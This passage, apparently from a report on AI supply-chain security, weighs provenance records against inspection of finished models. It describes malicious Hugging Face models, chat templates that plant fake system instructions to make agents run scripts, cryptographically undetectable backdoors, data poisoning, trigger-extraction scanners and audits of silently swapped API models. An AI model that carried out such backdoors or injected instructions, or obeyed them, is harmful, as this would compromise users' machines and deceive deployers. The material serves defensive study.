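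The current CVE rules, in force since 25 August 2026, allow this exception. Assigners may, but need not, treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to AI flaws by one of its working groups. The draft emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in models.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) issues its own identifiers, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. By comparison, the CVE Program assigned about 20,000 identifiers in 2019 alone.

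Even if a backdoored base model received an identifier, somebody would still have to work out which other models were affected. *TAIBOM* (2025) examined SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing a system's components. Both can attach a CVE identifier to a component, but neither links that identifier to the models trained with the component.

### Flagged models that stayed in use

The best evidence on how flawed models spread comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026), a study of the Hugging Face Hub. The study started from 16,977 models that a scanner from the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI publishes the warnings in a database that Hugging Face has integrated into the hub. The warnings cover files that can run hidden code when a program loads them, models that can do so while running, and models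 with a backdoor built into their structure. Many of the loading problems involve pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data.

The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the flagged models. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories. Some of these repositories had produced a total of 185 software packages, mostly container images. On the hub, 1,239 hosted applications referred to flagged models. One model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories.

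The study found 419 fine-tuned derivatives of 136 flagged models, and the scanner had flagged 43 of the derivatives too. The researchers traced the derivatives using the base_model tag, in which uploaders declare what model they started from. This method misses a derivative if its uploader omitted the tag, published the model elsewhere or, like the retailer, kept it private. The tag also gives the parent's name but not its exact revision, so it may not show whether the uploader started from a flawed file or a corrected one. The researchers believe their exposure figures are probably too low.

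A model derived from a flagged model does not necessarily share its flaw. The model that judges texts had 24 derivatives. Four had moved to SafeTensors, a safer file format, and may have lost the flaw as a result. The others kept the old format. The scanner had not checked most of the 24, so a derivative without a warning may still be flawed.

The researchers also studied how programmers use flagged models. They converted 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, into graphs of how data and control pass through the code. An algorithm then looked for structures that recurred around a flagged model's name. After removing redundant patterns they had 195, which they sorted into four types:

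- the code passes the name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model;
- it stores the name in a variable first;
- it passes the name through functions that the programmer wrote;
- it loads the model only if some condition holds.

None of the patterns checked the file's digest or the model's origin. The conditions in the last type only dealt with practical matters, such as which model to load or whether a copy was already on the machine.

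Nguyen and colleagues then found that the code used the models in a way that their flaws could affect in 553 of 554 relevant loading steps across five software frameworks. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or switched off a safeguard that the loading function offered.

These numbers measure exposure, not attacks. A model's name in a file does not prove that anyone runs the code, and the flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated testing. The scanner does not check for poisoned training data, and none of the 289 models in the analysis of loading steps had a backdoor warning. The study therefore provides much more evidence about dangerous files than about dangerous behaviour that a model has learned.

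Somebody had found and published the flaws, yet the models remained in thousands of repositories. This is a problem for the argument for recording changes, which rests on the claim that vulnerabilities persist because records are missing. Missing records cannot be the only cause. The researchers suggest that developers may put performance or convenience ahead of security, or may not know the risks, but they did not survey developers to find out.

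A defender of record-keeping can reply that the records were still incomplete, because each warning was attached to one model and not linked to the code, packages and derivatives that depended on it. On this reading, the security teams could tell whether there was a flaw but not where else it was. In ordinary software, tools such as npm audit compare a project's dependencies with published warnings and alert the programmer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equivalent tools for models are missing or immature, and recommend machine-readable vulnerability records that hubs could pass from each model to its derivatives.

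This reply explains why someone who uses a derivative might never have heard of the warning, but not why programmers disabled safeguards or why they keep using vulnerable packages in ordinary software, where the alerts exist. Several of the study's other recommendations don't require a model's history. For example, the few functions that most programs use to download models could warn anyone who requests a flagged one, and loading functions could be safe by default. A scanner can also check each derivative's file for dangerous code without a record of its parents. Reading the file doesn't help if the model has learned a backdoor from poisoned data, but a list of derivatives would at least help the security team find which models to check.

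## What inspecting a finished model can and cannot show

The second premise of the argument for recording changes is that examining a finished model does not reliably reveal a vulnerability. TrojAI, a programme launched by IARPA (a research agency of the US intelligence community), was an attempt to show that examination could work by finding backdoors in models after training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI focused on finished models because inspecting them does not require access to the training data. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of that data. The retailer with the support chatbot is in this position, since it downloaded its base model from another company.

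People who favour inspection can also argue that a model's behaviour can harm a customer whatever caused it, and that a clean history does not make a model safe. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts from data that nobody had tampered with. A model whose training images show cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, even though a perfect record of the model's training would contain no suspicious change.

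How well inspection works depends on whether the inspector is looking for malicious code in the model's file, a tampered template or architecture, or learned behaviour encoded in the weights.

### Malicious code in the file

Scanners check formats such as pickle for hidden instructions by reading the file without running it. According to *Models Are Codes* (2024), most search for particular libraries and function calls and do not work out what the code would do. They can therefore flag harmless files and miss harmful ones. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes such a miss. A 10-kilobyte file posing as a language model had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times, and every scanner there had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The attacker had packed the code in an old file format already known to get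 past scanners.

In November 2026 a security researcher, Düzgün, published a scan of Hugging Face through a project called Malspark. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November and found five malicious ones. All five were in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Two of them, from an account called Mir2k, contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program that could take over the user's machine. The attacker had put the program after the last block of weights, where the usual software never reads, so the models loaded and worked normally in chat. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

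The hidden program could not start by itself. On 26 November the attacker rewrote the chat template in both files so that the model began every reply with a PowerShell command, and a user who ran it would unpack and start the program. The other three repositories contained no program. Their templates inserted a fake system instruction whenever a message included a phrase such as "What is". The instruction was meant to make an AI agent with command-line access download and run a script.

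The hidden program is easy to check for once somebody thinks to look. A GGUF file begins with a list of its blocks of weights and their locations, so a scanner can calculate where the file should end and report anything substantial after that point. Malspark's free tool does this, also checks the template, and can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

### Why the counts differ so much

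Five repositories in 3.27 million is about 1.5 per million. But only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, and the tool Malspark released checks for two tricks specific to that format. If the scan made only those checks, the better figure is 5 in 226,310, or roughly 1 in 45,000, and the scan provides very little evidence about the other three million repositories.

Protect AI's scanner, whose warnings were the starting point for the 16,977 flagged models discussed earlier, produces far larger numbers than Malspark. The Next Web (2026) put the scanner's total in May at about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models. Such a count includes files that could be dangerous even if nobody meant harm, such as Hugging Face's own test model in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, whereas Malspark counted repositories where it had found an actual attack.

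Malspark also scanned only what was public on a single day, so it could not have found a malicious repository that Hugging Face had removed in May. That repository, described in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), imitated an OpenAI release and showed over 200,000 downloads before its removal. The malware was in a script next to the model. A few days after Malspark's scan, the security company JFrog found 3,501 malicious hosted applications and 201 model repositories, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Some of those model repositories were empty and others were just fake web pages leading to malware, so a scanner of model files would have found nothing in them.

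These counts show that inspection can find malicious code without any knowledge of a model's history, so premise 2 is weak for this target. They don't measure the share of models on the hub that are dangerous. Scanners miss some malicious code, but developers can add new checks for what they missed, and a firm can avoid much of the problem by accepting only formats that cannot contain a program.

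A history of changes would still help answer the questions that come after detection. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates Mir2k's first upload to 14 November and reports that both files contained the Windows program from the start. Faisal dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November, while 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports that the files were clean at first. Hugging Face has since disabled the repositories. Someone who downloaded one of these models in mid-November and wants to know whether the program is on their disk would do better to scan their own copy than to rely on any of these accounts.

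### Tampered templates and architectures

A chat template is a short program in readable text, which should make it easy to inspect, but the copy shown on the hub's web page may not match the one users download. Pillar Security (2025), a company that described this kind of attack more than a year before the Malspark scan, found that an attacker could make the page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. The company recommends checking the file for hidden instructions and unexpected if/else conditions. In June 2025 it reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models. Neither classed it as a vulnerability in its platform, which left users responsible for checking.

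Changing format does not remove the risk. SafeTensors does not allow extra data at the end of a file, but 黃 cites a warning from the security firm Spectrum Security that the format still relies on a separate settings file for the template.

Ordinary templates also contain conditions, for instance to handle a conversation that has no system prompt. The safest test is therefore to compare the template line by line with the one the original developer published. This form of inspection depends on one piece of history, a trustworthy copy of the original. Without it, a reader can still spot a crude insertion like "What is" followed by a command to download a script, but a subtler instruction, such as one to recommend a particular company's products when someone asks about insurance, could pass for a customisation.

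An altered architecture is harder to judge. The architecture is the fixed sequence of calculations that a model performs with its weights. An attacker can add a branch that takes over when the model receives a certain input. An inspector who has the file can see every calculation and might notice a branch that does not belong, but cryptographers have proved that it may be impossible to work out what triggers it.

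### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, without the bank being able to find out.

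Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one, Train, produces a classifier h that answers −1 or 1. The dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

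| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

is negligible. Here A = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor, "feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. So a test may raise the alarm as often as it likes, but it will do so almost exactly as often for clean classifiers as for backdoored ones. A black-box test can only submit inputs and read the answers. A white-box test gets the full description of the classifier, including its weights.

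The black-box theorem applies to any training procedure. Its proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Random inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the bank's tests find nothing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

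Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights, but a person who finds it still cannot feasibly construct an input that activates the backdoor. Watching the attacker use the backdoor doesn't help either, because a signature for one loan application does not work on another.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers much less. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces classifiers of the form

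h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Training chooses only the weights wᵢ, while the random vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ stay fixed. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which the product gᵢ·k with a secret vector k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the answer.

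Telling these vectors from truly random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no feasible test can find the backdoor, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The paper gives a similar construction for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption. This backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures, since anyone who sees an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

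The theorem supports premise 2 less than the paper's title suggests. The white-box proof depends on a layer that stays random, whereas training adjusts every layer of an ordinary neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive training. Their work covers classifiers, not chatbots. They rule out a general method that could certify any model from any source as clean, but scanners might still catch most of the backdoors that attackers use.

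In the white-box construction, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an accurate log of the program and data would not reveal the attack. To rule it out, the bank would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that the trainer had drawn them fairly.

### What poisoning can and cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than the dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attacks in which the rule that defines the trigger affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which determine whether each example teaches normal or malicious behaviour. If a model can learn the rule from m labelled examples, a defender who has as many can run the same training program and recover the rule about as accurately, so a rule that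 is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models told triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both the backdoored models and the defender's models were then about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

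The hard part for a defender is getting examples of the trigger, and a retailer that has never seen it has none to learn from. Kaneko tried to get around this with an existing search method that proposes likely triggers and tests how the model responds. It worked when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, though it needed more samples, but most runs failed with ten. An archive of the training data would contain real examples of the trigger, though nobody would have marked them as such.

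### Searching real models for learned backdoors

The TrojAI programme began in 2020, and its evaluators tested competing teams' detectors on models they had kept back. Weight analysis, one of two approaches that stood out, compares statistics of a model's weights with those of other models, without running the model. It was fast, and worked best on small models when the inspector had reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from normal variation.

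Trigger inversion works backwards from the damage. For an image classifier M, the inspector picks a category y and searches for a small change t that makes the classifier answer y for almost any image x:

find the t that minimises the average of loss(M(x + t), y)

If a tiny change works for one category and not for others, it is probably a trigger. Reese and colleagues judge searching for such changes to be arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as models got bigger, but it needs far more computing power. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

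Language models are much harder to inspect because the inspector knows neither the trigger nor the text it produces. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe the traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. They advise organisations to combine testing with checks on where models and data came from. That advice is better evidence for premise 2 than the same advice from a seller of record-keeping tools would be, because it comes from a programme set up to inspect finished models.

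Microsoft published a more encouraging result less than two weeks after the date of the TrojAI report. Its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to output its own trigger, which avoids searching all possible triggers. A backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoning examples that created the backdoor. When prompted with only the special markers from its chat template, it often outputs fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that complete poisoning examples often leak this way.

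The scanner then finds strings that recur in the leaked text and scores each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. An incomplete trigger also tends to work, and in some models a single token was enough, which cuts the search from 10¹⁵ possibilities to 100,000. The scanner requires the model's files, so it cannot check a model that customers reach only over the internet.

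Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, before and after planting backdoors in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, even a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

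The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. If a share b of models have a backdoor, and a scanner detects a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models would then have a backdoor. That error rate could be tolerable for a retailer checking one model before launching a chatbot, since a false alarm would only mean choosing another model. A hub scanning millions of models would wrongly flag tens of thousands of them.

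Microsoft says its method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several. The retailer's imagined backdoor instead approves refunds in whatever words suit the conversation. Not every backdoor responds to approximate versions of its trigger, as the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues showed, and an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore them.

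Triggers that are a topic or a situation, rather than a particular string, seem even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea of leaked training data on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step of Microsoft's scanner. The paper's own method, which compares the internal activity of two models, made that one text stand out. The method also picked out politically sensitive topics about China as the largest anomaly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used Chinese model. The paper attributes this to deliberate censorship added after the main training. So inspection can uncover something about a released model that researchers did not plant.

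Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation triggered a model's bad behaviour, assuming that the behaviour itself was already known. A real inspector would rarely have that advantage. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Knowing that a model is poisoned justifies discarding it, but without the trigger a security team can't tell what an attacker could have done with the model or test whether a repair has worked.

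Results are better when the inspector can observe the model while the trigger is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to predict whether it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one. Such a detector is useful as an alarm in a running system, but a buyer can't use it to find out beforehand whether the alarm will ever go off.

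Premise 2 therefore holds for learned behaviour at present, with a partial exception for backdoors that produce a fixed output in small and medium-sized open models. It is uncertain how long it will hold, because the Microsoft scanner already does something that the TrojAI report, written about the same time, described as out of reach for traditional methods.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

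Inspecting the training data instead of the model may not avoid the problem. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picked up a preference for owls by training on number sequences generated by another model with that preference. A person reading those sequences would find no reference to owls.

The researchers also gave a mathematical explanation, which shows why the two models must share a starting point. Say that both begin with weights θ. A little training then moves the first model, the teacher, to θ + δ, where the change δ includes its new trait. The second model, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. As long as δ is small, the gap between their outputs is approximately Jδ, where J is the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small step of gradient descent on the squared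 gap moves the student's weights by an amount proportional to

JᵀJδ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the direction δ:

δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, and usually moves them partly along it. This is true whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, the gap in outputs mostly reflects the difference between the two starting points, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands, so it helps explain the effect but does not predict its size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how widely the effect occurs outside one method of fine-tuning.

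Strictly speaking, subliminal learning is not evidence for premise 2. Cloud and colleagues discovered the student's preference by asking the finished model for its favourite animal, which is a form of inspection. Such a trait needs no trigger, so a tester who knows what to ask will find it. But a tester can ask only a limited number of questions, and nothing in the data indicates which ones to choose.

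If a record of origin names the teacher model that generated a dataset, and the teacher's base model, a developer can see whether the student starts from the same base and can test the teacher for bad behaviour before using its output. Without such a test, the record does not show whether the teacher behaves badly. The retailer trains each new version of its chatbot on conversations that an earlier version wrote, and the two versions often share a base model. Saving the model's version with each conversation would take a few bytes.

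## Detecting changes that nobody recorded

A firm that runs its own chatbot can save the model's version with each conversation. Many firms instead rent a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send prompts to the provider's servers and receive replies. These firms can save only the provider's name for the model, and the system behind that name can change, as the Claude faults showed. Researchers have found ways to detect such a change from the replies alone. Other methods compare downloadable weights to tell whether two models are related. If these methods work well enough, a security team could do without some of the records it needs according to premise 3.

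### Telling a change from noise

Some APIs return log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model computed for the most likely next tokens. A token with a probability of 37% has a logprob of about −1. Logprobs are more informative than text because a small shift in the probabilities often doesn't change the chosen token.

The same prompt does not give exactly the same logprobs every time, even if nobody has changed anything. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change how it rounds them. Successive requests may also go to different chips. A customer who checked only whether the values were equal would get constant false alarms.

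Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, solve this with a permutation test. The customer sends one prompt several times in each of two periods and averages each token's logprob within each period. The test statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of tokens. The customer then pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and computes S again, many times over. If nothing has changed, the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

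Suppose a customer sends a prompt four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and the API returns logprobs for two tokens:

| Token | Monday | Average | Tuesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.02, −0.98, −1.01, −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.11, −1.08, −1.12, −1.09 | −1.10 |
| B | −2.03, −1.97, −2.01, −1.99 | −2.00 | −1.93, −1.89, −1.91, −1.87 | −1.90 |

Both averages moved by 0.10, so S is 0.10. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the days swapped give an S this large, because Monday's values do not overlap with Tuesday's. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Token A's probability fell from about 37% to 33%. A customer who could only count how often token A appeared would need roughly 2,900 replies from each day for an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

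### One token in, one token out

Chauvin and colleagues prompt the model with the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Longer prompts were only about one percentage point better. A prompt unrelated to the change can still reveal it, because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. Some alterations are fine-tuning runs of between 1 and 512 steps, while others delete some of the weights or add random noise to the weights. Log probability tracking distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.915. Asking the model 100 algebra questions from a standard exam scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that compares samples of text, scored 0.670.

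The confidence intervals for tracking and the exam overlap, so tracking may not be much more accurate overall. But at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with tracking, $332 with the exam and $146 with Model Equality Testing. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

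### How often rented models change

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where they monitored 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the original.

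These are suspected changes because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. At least one change, at the provider Chutes, was probably trivial because the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed. The researchers also probably missed many small changes, because they counted a change only if S exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations.

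Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* they developed a method that needs only text. The method sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable token, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and numerical noise determines which one it picks. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model picks the same token every time.

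The customer finds five such prompts and later sends each one three times. If two tokens are still evenly tied, a prompt produces three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, and all five prompts do so in only about one check in 1,000. On an extended version of TinyChange, the method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative scored 0.61 at that price and reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

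Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, though the study was short and used different endpoints and a different threshold. The researchers could directly confirm only one of the eight changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer and larger one and announced this in its public changelog. The two studies indicate that rented models change, but neither establishes how many of the changes were unannounced.

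### Providers that may be hiding something

Monitoring compares an endpoint with its own past, so it cannot detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the start. A provider might, for example, save money by charging for a large model but running a quantized copy. For an open-weight model, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its replies with the provider's.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) tested several ways to detect that a provider has swapped its model, and found that a dishonest provider could defeat most of them. Classifiers that can usually tell different models apart by their style were right only about 50% of the time when distinguishing quantized copies from the originals, no better than guessing. When asked to identify itself, a model gave at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could usually make it pose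 as another company's model. On one exam, the quantized version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8%, close to the original's 78.2%. A provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Model Equality Testing did better on large models, but it failed when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the quantized copy. Even with random sampling turned off, replies from API services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model over 100 prompts. Cai and colleagues judged logprobs to be the strongest software-based evidence, but a provider can stop returning them.

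The Rank-based Uniformity Test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, is designed to be hard for the provider to notice. The auditor takes 100 ordinary user prompts and sends each to the API once. The auditor's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. Each reply gets a score based on how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens its words appear. The auditor then calculates, for each prompt,

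r = (number of local replies that score lower than the API's reply) / 100

breaking ties at random. If both models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API's model tends to choose less likely words, the values bunch up near 1. A standard statistical test then measures how uneven they are.

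The researchers varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the chance of detection over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit quantization. For 8-bit quantization, it was 0.13 for a Llama model and 0.05 for both a Gemma and a Mistral model. The test is set to flag an unchanged model up to 5% of the time, so a score of 0.05 means it detected nothing. The test detected LoRA fine-tuning after one pass through 500 examples. That training used a learning rate 100 times higher than TinyChange's, so LoRA may be easier to detect in practice than TinyChange suggests.

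When Zhu and colleagues audited real providers, their test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at both Nebius and Novita in more than 96% of trials. This doesn't prove that either company swapped the model. In the same audit, Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time, because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, it flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

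### Why honesty is hard to define statistically

The null hypothesis of the Rank-based Uniformity Test, meaning the claim the test can refute, is that the API and the local copy give every reply the same probability. An honest provider can easily make this claim false without changing the weights, through its choice of prompt, settings or serving software. For example, some providers add a default system prompt or a penalty for repetition. Providers seldom document these choices.

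The auditor really wants to test a looser claim. Let W be the advertised weights and C the set of all honest combinations of the other settings. The null hypothesis is then

for some c in C, p(reply | prompt) = f(prompt, reply; W, c)

Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. The auditor may accuse the provider only if the replies would be surprising under every honest combination. A larger C protects more honest providers but also makes it easier to hide a substitution.

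Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get around part of this problem by observing that honest settings tend to shift all the replies together, while occasional substitution produces a few odd ones. They run each reply through the genuine model and calculate

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the reply's token at position t is under the genuine model, Hₜ is the expected value of sₜ, and σₜ² is its variance. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the z scores center on zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and takes the strictest result.

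With 200 requests per audit, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers simulated a provider that diverts 10% of requests to another model, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In their short-reply comparison, the Rank-based Uniformity Test and Model Equality Testing never detected 10% substitution when they, like the method, had to allow for all the honest configurations.

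The method's accuracy depends on its list of honest configurations. When the researchers left repetition penalties off that list, it flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. It flagged another endpoint, whose provider openly adds a system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The method also missed most substitutions when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. Audits with long replies caught these at most 7% of the time, so a provider that went back to an older release with a known flaw might escape notice.

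Mei and colleagues count quantized weights as an honest configuration, but Cai, Zhu and their colleagues treat undisclosed quantization as a form of substitution. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on what the provider promised its customers.

### Inferring ancestry from weights

A person who can download a model's weights has much better evidence. Two developers who train the same architecture from different random starting points end up with unrelated numbers in corresponding positions, even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning moves the numbers only slightly. One can therefore look for common ancestry by measuring the cosine similarity of two lists of weights u and v:

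cos(u, v) = Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² × √Σvᵢ²)

This score equals 1 if the lists are identical and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool compares samples of the weights, so it needed only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

Token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for its tokens, provide another clue. Training gives related words similar lists. A tool can measure how similar the lists are for various pairs of tokens in one model, then check whether the second model has the same pattern. According to Cisco, the networking company, this pattern is unique to a training run and survives fine-tuning.

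In April 2026, Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that combines this signal with four others from the weights. It ignores the tokenizer when it calculates a match, because unrelated models often share one. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that, in a test on 111 pairs of models, the kit was right about 96.4% of the pairs and had a precision of 98.1%. These figures imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme alterations, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers.

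Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* may do worse on new models, since Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each signal should count. According to its documentation, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" for two models with closely matching architectures without using the weight score. But Cisco's announcement says an architecture description cannot show whether one developer copied another's weights, so a careful user would also read the separate weight score.

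Academic tools have had similar success on small tests. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 models with 8 possible ancestors. They found the right parent for all 13 models that had one and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. Their tool can also work out the recipe of a merged model. Rearranging the earlier formula for merging a support model with a Dutch one gives

W_merged − W_Dutch = α (W_support − W_Dutch)

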